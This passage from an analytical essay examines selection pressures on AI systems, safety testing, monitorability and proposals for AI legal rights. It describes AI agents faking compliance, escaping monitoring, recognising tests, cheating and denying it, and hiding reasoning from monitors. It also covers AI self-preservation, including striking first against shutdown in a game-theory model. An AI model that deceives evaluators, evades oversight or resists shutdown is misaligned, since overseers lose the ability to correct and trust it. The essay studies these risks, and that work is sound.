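*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the model Cowen asked for because it includes how people respond to AI. It describes lineages of AI instances that share a design. In each generation, an instance either uses all its resources to spread ("self-directed") or gives up a fraction c of them to help humans ("aligned"). Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure or a fault in shared software, hits the whole lineage at once. Its instances then need someone to restore them, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped.

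Suppose that people restore only aligned instances, and that the lineage can't restore itself. Let p be the chance of a shock in any generation, f the share of instances that help, h the number of offspring a restored instance leaves, and m the number a self-directed instance leaves in normal times. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

p log(fh) + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Setting the slope to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc), which simplifies to f = p/c. If the chance of a shock is 5% (p = 0.05) and helping reduces an instance's growth by 10% (c = 0.10), selection favours lineages in which half the instances help people. Helping works like insurance, because an entirely self-directed lineage grows faster in normal times but the first shock wipes it out.

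Two things weaken this incentive: people misjudge which instances helped, and lineages may learn to restore themselves. Let s be the chance that people restore an aligned instance, and 1 − s the chance that they restore a self-directed one. Let a be the lineage's own restoration capacity as a fraction of what humans provide. The favoured share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. In the same example, an accuracy of 90% (s = 0.9) lowers the share from 50% to 38%. If the lineage also has a third of the humans' restoration capacity, the share falls to zero. When people restore instances indiscriminately, selection never favours helping, however much AI depends on humans, because self-directed lineages get the same support without paying for it.

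This model supports Cowen's point about rewards. Selection can favour full alignment if people also give helpful instances extra resources in normal times. The rewards have to make up for what instances lose by helping, after allowing for mistakes. If helping takes 10% of an instance's normal output and accuracy is 90%, a reward worth 12.5% of that output is enough.

### When human control ends

People can also control reproduction directly by restricting systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao call the end of this control "decoupling", which roughly corresponds to moving from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem scenario.

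Even before decoupling, harsh penalties can backfire. In one example, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. An instance can comply at a cost of 10%, fake compliance at a cost of 15%, or escape monitoring at a cost of 20%. The penalty is the fraction of offspring lost by any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed. Growth is relative to an unpunished self-directed instance:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
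|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Honest compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that, faking does better, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake, while fakes always pass in the model. Halving the rate of these mistakes to 5% removes the upper limit. As in Eicher's simulations, better judgement is more effective than harsher selection.

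After decoupling, the mixture of behaviours that people established no longer matters in the long run, so early alignment lasts only if people keep rewarding it. The population moves towards whatever share of helping the remaining conditions reward, as long as a lineage with that share exists. If helping no longer brings an advantage, the least aligned lineage still present takes over. For example, if helping reduces an instance's reproduction by 5% per generation, shocks are rare, and people restore instances regardless of their alignment, then after 50 AI generations the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value.

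The decline can also be slow enough to mislead people. In three simulated cases where people still favoured aligned instances, at least 87% of behaviour remained aligned 50 AI generations after decoupling, although the populations were heading for 48%, 38% and 20%. They took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to those levels. Lo and Zhao assume that a generation lasts three months to a year, so this would take at least 150 years. At one generation a week, it would take about 12 to 42 years, and Hendrycks expects generations to become shorter than that.

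Lo and Zhao also doubt that people will keep directing their help to the right systems. Evaluating AI takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so people who leave the work to others do better. In the model, people inherit this tendency, and careful evaluators die out over human generations if the benefits are shared equally. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because real societies can pay for evaluation through taxes or require companies to fund it.

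Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to sustain human population growth. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred. Within ten human generations, alignment reached the level needed for continued growth in 52% of them. In one simulation where it did not, early shocks were rarer, so the AI population grew faster and the human population declined before alignment could reach that level.

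Like Eicher's simulation, this model describes selection in a theoretical population. Lo and Zhao say that its parameters are hard to estimate and that its thresholds aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that helping humans reduces an AI's ability to spread, so it can't show that competition favours self-serving AI. That assumption may be wrong for many of today's products, since people pay for useful systems and developers build on them. This could change if people could no longer tell which systems helped them, or if AI systems no longer needed people's support. People can choose which behaviour to reward and which systems to restrict until decoupling, but after that they can only offer rewards, which matter less as AI systems become able to support themselves.

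## Whether safety research weakens harmful selection or speeds the race

In the simulations by Eicher and by Lo and Zhao, judging AI systems more accurately helped more than applying stronger selection or harsher punishment. That accuracy has to come from safety research, the only one of Hendrycks's remedies that a developer can pursue without waiting for a law or for a rival to agree.

Safety research can change a population of AI systems by finding the unsafe ones before people copy them. It can also reduce the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. When this tax is very small, safer systems can compete with less safe ones.

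### How many unsafe systems testers need to catch

In the earlier example, 10% of AI agents have loose constraints and a fitness of 1.2, and the rest are strict and have a fitness of 1.0. Suppose that in every generation testers find and remove a share q of the loose agents before anyone copies them. The fitness of the loose agents is then

1.2(1 − q)

The loose agents' fitness is below 1 if testers catch more than one sixth of them, the same threshold as for retraining. If testers catch 30%, fitness falls to 0.84, and the loose share drops from 10% to about 1.4% in 12 generations, whereas without testing it would have grown to about half. If testers catch only 10%, the loose agents still spread, but they take 29 generations to reach half.

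Testers need to catch a smaller share of loose agents when safety reduces agents' abilities less. If better methods gave strict agents most of the loose agents' abilities, so that loose agents got only 5% more copies, testers would need to catch just 4.8% of them. Removing strict agents by mistake raises the share testers need to catch. With the original 20% advantage, testers who accidentally remove 5% of strict agents need to catch almost 21% of loose ones.

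These targets are modest, because even a test that misses most unsafe agents can turn selection against them, as long as it is equally likely to catch each one.

### Agents that pass every test

Some agents may be much harder to catch than others. Suppose one loose agent in a hundred can recognise a test and behave strictly until it ends. These hidden agents start at 0.1% of the population and keep their fitness of 1.2. Testers catch half of the other loose agents in every generation.

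Over the first ten generations, testing cuts the share of agents that fail the test from about 5% to 0.03%, and fewer than 1% of all agents are still loose. But nearly all of those are the hidden kind, which make up 4% of the population after 20 generations and more than half after 38. Without testing, the hidden agents would never have exceeded 1%, because the other loose agents would have spread just as fast.

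Hendrycks also worried about AIs that recognise tests. Tests before release could not catch an agent that became selfish only afterwards, which he said might happen if the agent gained power and found that selfishness helped with its other goals.

The hidden agents win in the example because the tests never improve. If testers learned to catch more than a sixth of the hidden agents, those agents' share would start to fall too. Safety research therefore has to keep finding new ways to detect concealment, including in systems that people already use.

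### What testers could detect in late 2026

Researchers have made measurable progress on safeguards against misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these safeguards by trying to break them. In December 2025 the government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, though every system tested was still vulnerable in some way.

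The evidence on detecting what a model itself conceals is less encouraging. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one set of AISI tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert.

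A system is monitorable if people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their limits as poorly understood. Often one AI model monitors another by reviewing its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to study how oversight might degrade as AI improves. By December AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

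One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down its reasoning. The best earlier model in the tests managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

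Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. The model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of its alignment.

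This evidence suggests that models are getting better at passing tests they would otherwise fail, which is the only ability the hidden agents in the example need. It does not show that a population of hidden agents is already growing. A model can cheat on a task without pursuing a secret aim, and the experiment on leaving out reasoning measured what models do under instruction, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

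### Safety benchmarks that mostly measured capability

Some research that developers call safety work may not make AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Hendrycks, who co-wrote this criticism, supports safety research.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. Higher scores mean safer models on every benchmark, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

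| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get round safety rules | −31.4% |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | −66.8% |
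| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to general capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and announce progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

The choice of formula alone can make a measure of calibration correlate with accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Suppose that it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, while another says either 90% or 10% and is right nine times out of ten. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared errors, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. It is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. Across language models,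 the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on one large test of knowledge, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

In the selection example, a test of this kind would not work as a filter. If loose agents were also more capable, it might even remove more strict agents than loose ones.

The study shows that capability raises many safety scores, but not that safety research raises capability. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback is better evidence for the second claim. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

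Ren and colleagues still supported safety research. They wanted researchers to report how strongly new benchmarks correlate with capability and to choose problems that larger models would not solve anyway. The lower half of the table lists several such problems, which were getting worse as models improved.

Their figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the research agenda has since moved in the direction they wanted. Casper and colleagues give priority to the problems of models recognising tests or undermining control, which grow with capability. They also write that people still regularly game and exhaust new capability benchmarks, so good scores need to be interpreted carefully.

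### When safer technology leads to greater risks

Safety research could also succeed and still leave the world no safer. Drivers may go faster if they wear seatbelts, an effect economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect in a race between two states to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of an accident that would be disastrous for both.

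Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state can deploy a restrained AI weapon with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% risk. It will accept at most 10 extra percentage points of risk for the powerful weapon, so it chooses the restrained one. Researchers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 10%. The state switches, and the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. If the researchers had reduced the powerful weapon's risk to 1%, the switch would have lowered the risk of disaster from 2% to 1%.

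Now suppose that the state fears its rival so much that it will accept 30 extra percentage points of risk. It deploys the powerful weapon from the start, and the same research cuts the risk from 30% to 10%.

Safety improvements can therefore backfire only while rivals are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology. If they would deploy it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk. So the objection is weakest in the situation Hendrycks fears most, where competition is so fierce that nobody holds back. It is stronger where developers or states still show some restraint, because a partial safety improvement might end that restraint.

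The research group Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager on an interactive version of a related model. In the version described in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, extra risk-taking can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But a company that already gets nearly all the performance it can has little to gain from taking more risk, so safety improvements reduce the danger. Total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers such a rise highly unlikely in practice.

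The effect of safety research also depends on its timing. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with a case in which outsiders do their safety work after a lab has fixed its plans, so the lab cannot respond by taking more risk. Real labs keep making new plans, however, and can take the outsiders' work into account next time.

Companies might similarly respond to better tests by loosening their agents' constraints further. But if testers catch half of all loose agents, those agents spread only if looseness more than doubles the number of copies people make. Companies would have to loosen constraints a great deal, or learn how to avoid the tests, to cancel out that benefit.

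### Methods that cost performance

Training on human feedback spread partly because it made models more useful. A method that makes a system safer but slower, or more likely to turn down profitable work, lacks that advantage. So the complaints that safety research speeds up AI and that developers ignore it tend to apply to different methods.

Some evidence suggests that developers leave useful methods unused. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They also report that revenue from frontier models had grown by more than 400% in a year and that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts.

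Competition may push developers who are losing to take more safety risks. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment tested people playing a game rather than companies, but the result fits the worry that a developer will drop an expensive precaution when it most needs to catch up.

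*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason for more optimism about developers who are doing well. If each further gain in capability is worth less than the last, a more capable developer will give up more capability for safety. Redwood Research adds that this effect is weaker in practice because advances reach rivals through products, new hires and hacking. A developer who can't keep a lead can give up less capability for safety.

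Governments could subsidise safer AI. In the selection example, a subsidy that let people make 20% more copies of strict agents would cancel the loose agents' advantage. But it can be hard to know which developer to subsidise. In the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, it is usually better to subsidise the more careful developer if its competitor thinks disaster is almost impossible. If the competitor is only moderately less careful, subsidising the competitor can sometimes be better.

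A rule that every developer must test its systems avoids this choice, and it turns selection against loose agents if the tests catch more than a sixth of them. But the rule binds only the developers within its reach. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Researchers can still reach some developers outside the rule by publishing safety methods that cost little to use.

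### Safety research that rivals can share

If rivals share a safety method, safety becomes easier for all of them, and none has to fall behind to use it. But the same work might improve a rival's AI. Bucknall and colleagues consider whether joint research would advance AI capabilities in general, help one side more than the other, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

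Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification carries relatively little risk. Verification means checking another party's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. A method for checking such claims probably wouldn't make anyone's AI more capable. Inspectors might still learn secrets about a data centre, and one side could build a flaw into the method that let it fake compliance. They suggest developing the methods in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

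Shared protocols, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents, are also fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know, though states may still push for standards that favour their own companies.

Joint testing is more difficult because testers need techniques that bring out a model's best performance, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their models. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks could also reveal national secrets, so rivals would find it easier to start with tests for false or biased content.

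Shared computing facilities are also risky because a computer that runs large safety experiments can train dangerous systems too. Bucknall and colleagues expect joint work on testing or infrastructure to be harder to arrange, though they don't reject it.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. American and Chinese AI researchers also have working relationships to build on. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have co-written more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors.

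*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research problems that experts from competing countries and companies could agree on. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. Contributors to the 2026 edition came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Casper and colleagues compare this cooperation to how Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information. They suggest that AI rivals could likewise share some methods for verification and risk assessment, including the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous.

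Agreeing on a list requires little of the participants and doesn't commit their employers to fund the research or use the results. Still, the list identifies work that could begin before governments trust each other enough to limit AI itself.

Risk compensation is another reason for rivals to begin with verification. If they share a method that makes a powerful weapon somewhat safer, one of them could be tempted to deploy it. Methods for checking each other's claims don't make the weapon safer, but they help both sides agree not to use it.

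## Whether legal rights would entrench AI systems or reduce conflict with them

Safety tests keep dangerous AI systems from spreading only if people remain free to withdraw or retrain the systems that fail. Legal rights for AI could limit that freedom, which is why Hendrycks advises against granting any for the next several decades. Other scholars think a few rights would make people safer, because an AI system with something to lose from conflict would have a reason to avoid it.

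The law currently treats AI systems as the property of whoever makes them, so a company can freely copy, alter or delete its own systems. Each possible right would change this differently.

### How each right would affect fitness

A right not to be deleted would stop people from removing a system, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to copy it. Suppose a population has 900 agents with strict constraints and 100 with loose ones, and people stop copying the loose kind. If nobody may delete the loose agents, their share falls only as the strict agents multiply, from 10% to about 5% when the number of strict agents doubles. The right would matter much less if a company could satisfy it by keeping a copy in storage, since nobody uses or builds on a system that is switched off.

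A right for AI systems to keep their goals would affect the other term of the Price equation, the change between parents and offspring. In the earlier example, developers cancelled the loose agents' advantage by retraining 15% of their successors. Developers could lose that option if the law required an AI system's consent to retraining.

Owning property would let an AI system pay for its own spread. If each copy earned 20% a year more than it cost to run, and the surplus went to running more copies, one copy would become about six after ten years. People would still influence the system's income by deciding whether to buy from it, but no owner would have to approve the copies. A right to make contracts would probably raise that income, because customers and suppliers could rely on courts to enforce their agreements. This right could also favour honest systems, if those that kept their promises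 got more business.

The right to vote would give AI systems influence over all the other rules, including those on who may delete or copy them. A right to copy themselves would have the largest direct effect, because AI systems that had been under human control could then legally reproduce without it.

### Votes for minds that can multiply

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered how democracy would cope with machine minds that deserved moral concern but could be copied as easily as software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million human voters and 10,000 digital ones, and that the digital population doubles every month. After ten months, the digital voters are in the majority and can rewrite tax and property law.

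Welfare payments would have the same problem. If every mind received an equal basic income, a growing digital population could push the payment below what a human needs to live. If the money went wherever it did the most good, nearly all of it might go to digital minds, which could be much cheaper to support. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

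They test possible restrictions by asking whether people would accept the same rule for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births. They might issue a fixed number of permits, or make parents put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, a country might require them to share their one vote with their duplicates. Under the same rule, an AI system that made 999 copies of itself would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would bring it no extra political power.

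Requiring copies to share a vote works only if officials can tell which systems are copies. A developer could claim extra votes by changing each copy slightly or by training new systems with nearly the same goals. A limit on the total number of digital voters would be harder to evade, but it would deny some minds a vote merely because they came later.

### The case for withholding rights

Hendrycks thinks humans and AIs might someday share society fairly, but that giving up influence over AI systems' fitness too early would probably put people in a "no-win situation". He also advises against building AIs that can suffer or otherwise deserve rights. People who had built such AIs would have to choose between wronging them and losing control of them.

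AI systems might also gain protection they don't deserve. In a story by Hendrycks, some agents take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and governments respond by giving AIs a right not to be "killed" or switched off. The agents wouldn't need to plan this. Suppose 1% of agents behave as if they can suffer, and in every generation people spare these but delete 10% of the others before copying the survivors. If the agents are otherwise alike, those that seem to suffer make up half the population after 44 generations, even if none of them feels anything.

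Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, raised a similar worry in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He feared that many people "will start to believe in the illusion of AIs as conscious entities" and then demand rights and even citizenship for them. He wants developers to avoid making systems that seem conscious. This would leave selection fewer such systems to favor, but users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that a company that followed his advice could lose customers to one that didn't.

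Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is more concerned about shutdown. He told the Guardian in December 2025 that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", and noted that AI models had already shown signs of self-preservation in experiments. His objection applies to a right to keep running, but not to every right. Corporations, for instance, can own property even though courts can dissolve them.

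The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects that treating machines as persons obscures the responsibility of the people who make and use them. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she wrote that robots are "fully owned by us", and that people determine their goals and behaviour. Catholic World News reported that Pope Leo XIV gave AI scientists a similar warning in October 2026, saying that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. This concern applies whether or not AI is conscious. A company could, for example, blame an AI "person" with no money for harm caused by the company's own decisions. Companies can already do something similar by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets.

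### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures ruling out AI personhood, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In Tennessee, the Senate approved SB 837 by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2. The bill, which excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

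Other states have considered bills of their own. Oklahoma's bill had passed the House and won a committee's approval by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) also lists bills in Pennsylvania, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.

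Ohio's House Bill 469, sponsored by Thad Claggett, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. The bill would also stop an AI from being a spouse, a manager or an owner of property. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* described it in 2026 as still under consideration. In Kentucky, a bill from Representative Adrielle Camuel would ensure that AI isn't considered a person and prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, James (2026) reported in September in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

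A legislature can decide who counts as a legal person, but not whether a machine is sentient. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article published by the California Law Review, finds that legislators in Idaho and Utah based personhood on genetics. A genetic criterion doesn't explain why both states also recognise corporations as legal persons.

The laws preserve an owner's power to shut a system down, which is what Hendrycks wants. They do less to limit AI's practical power, since a company can still let a system manage money in the company's name. Later legislatures could repeal them, and another state or country might offer AI systems legal status to attract their business.

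### Why both sides might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that withholding all rights from AI systems would itself be dangerous. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, both have positions at the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and share his fear of capable AI with goals that people don't want. They focus mainly on systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight with humans. They considered the AI systems of early 2026 too weak to qualify.

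A company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals only partly overlap with its own. In one example, an AI with 40% overlap is worth much less to the company than a replacement with 80%. If the AI resists, the police and the courts will side with the company. An AI that understands this has a reason to disable people before they can switch it off, and people who expect this have a reason to act even sooner.

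Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game. "Attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so it includes shutting down or retraining an AI. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

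If humans don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threats of punishment don't help, because AIs that already expect to be deleted have nothing more to lose.

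The payoffs are invented, but the dilemma depends on their order. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to break the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The dilemma also disappears if people have a reliable off switch, since an AI that was certain to lose would gain nothing by attacking. So the argument for rights is weakest while safety research keeps AI under control.

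### Why protection from deletion may not be enough

Salib and Goldstein modified their game to test whether a right not to be deleted would remove the AIs' reason to attack. In this version, the law stops companies from deleting their AIs but not from making them work. When humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting back, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving obedient AIs alone, so neither side would gain by changing course.

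However, this peace is fragile because it depends on having more than 4,000 to divide, with more than 3,000 for humans and more than 1,000 for AIs. In the original game, a one-sided attack left 5,000. If it had left 3,999, no division would have satisfied both sides, and the protection would have been useless.

AIs might also doubt that the protection would last. Better treatment for AIs leaves less for humans, so humans would be tempted to repeal the law when it became expensive. A company could also obey the law but give nearly all its computers to a protected system's successor, leaving the protected system with almost none. If humans expected AIs to become stronger, they would have a reason to attack the AIs while humans could still win.

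### How trade could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems three rights that could benefit both sides: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue people who cause damage. Corporations already have all three. For instance, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals.

Suppose that people and an AI can trade, and that each side gets 1 without a trade and 3 if both keep their promises. If no court could enforce the bargain, either side could get 5 by taking what the other had delivered and giving nothing in return. An enforceable contract removes this temptation because a court would make the cheater compensate the other side, leaving each with only 2 after legal costs. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who would rather threaten it than pay it.

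Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a war nobody would be left to enforce it against the winner. But courts can enforce small bargains, and the gains from these add up. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than the 5,000 a side would gain from a successful surprise attack.

Even then, each side would still want to attack if it expected the other to do so. Let V be the total value of trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side remains peaceful. It is better to keep the peace if

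pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

or, rearranged, if p is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000). With V at 5,001, each side would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the other. With V at 10,000, a chance above 17% would be enough. Trade therefore has to be worth far more than an attack, and not just slightly more. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be enormous, and they think that granting rights early would also show AIs that people intend to cooperate.

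The calculation also favors trade by giving an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. It seems more natural to assume that an AI keeps its earnings and adds what it seizes. In that case only future trade can deter it, and it would attack a peaceful partner once it expected fewer than 1,667 further trades.

The calculation also counts a distant trade as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3/0.0006, or 5,000. At any higher discount, no number of trades would be enough. This may not matter if humans and AIs make billions of trades a year, since the discount from one trade to the next would then be tiny.

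There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side still had something to offer the other.

### Whether far stronger AIs would still trade

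Hendrycks expects human help to become worth less than the trouble of arranging it. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs could still gain from hiring people who were worse than them at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300, but the lawyer should still hire the accountant because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

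An AI can run many copies at once, so it is more likely to be short of computer chips or energy than of time. If it is short of chips, it might pay people to maintain its machines and save its computing power for more valuable work. Employing people wouldn't use up the chips, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so if energy is scarce and the AI does the work more efficiently, it has a reason to take the energy and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that, in that case, trade would no longer protect anyone.

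Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition from easily copied minds could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little to support a human. And comparative advantage doesn't show that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by robbing them.

The cost of fighting deters robbery. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AIs instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, they could expect about 98% from fighting, so people could get at most 2% in a peaceful division.

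A small share might be enough, however. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people could get most of what they want from 0.01% of all resources, because digital minds could make the world vastly richer. But it would be hard to make this arrangement last. An AI that could take the remaining 0.01% without losing anything would have no selfish reason to leave it alone, and Salib and Goldstein agree that rights can't restrain an AI that powerful.

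### Whether property would pay for AI's spread

Rights could also help to create such an AI. Salib and Goldstein concede that a moderately powerful system might keep the peace while it accumulated wealth, spend the money on becoming stronger, and attack once it had nothing left to fear or gain from people. Rights would then have delayed the war from a time when people might have won it to a time when they were certain to lose.

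Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely war is without rights and how likely peace is to last with them. Suppose that people have a 50% chance of winning a war now and no chance later. If war is certain without rights, which is close to what Salib and Goldstein assume, granting rights helps as long as the resulting peace has more than a 50% chance of lasting. But if war is only 60% likely without rights, people already have a 70% chance of either avoiding war or winning it, so the peace would need more than a 70% chance of lasting. People who disagree about how likely war is without rights can therefore disagree about granting them, even if they accept the rest of the argument.

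Salib and Goldstein would reduce the danger by attaching duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, or spend its money on weapons or political influence. Regulators might require it to record how it used its computing power and to share copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their affairs fully private. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, and note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property without the vote.

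Fines could deter an AI from breaking these rules only if it has property to lose. Salib and Goldstein also want penalties to reflect how much a violation helped an AI to escape control, since the violation may not have caused any damage yet. For emergencies, they suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips, which would hurt AIs far more than people.

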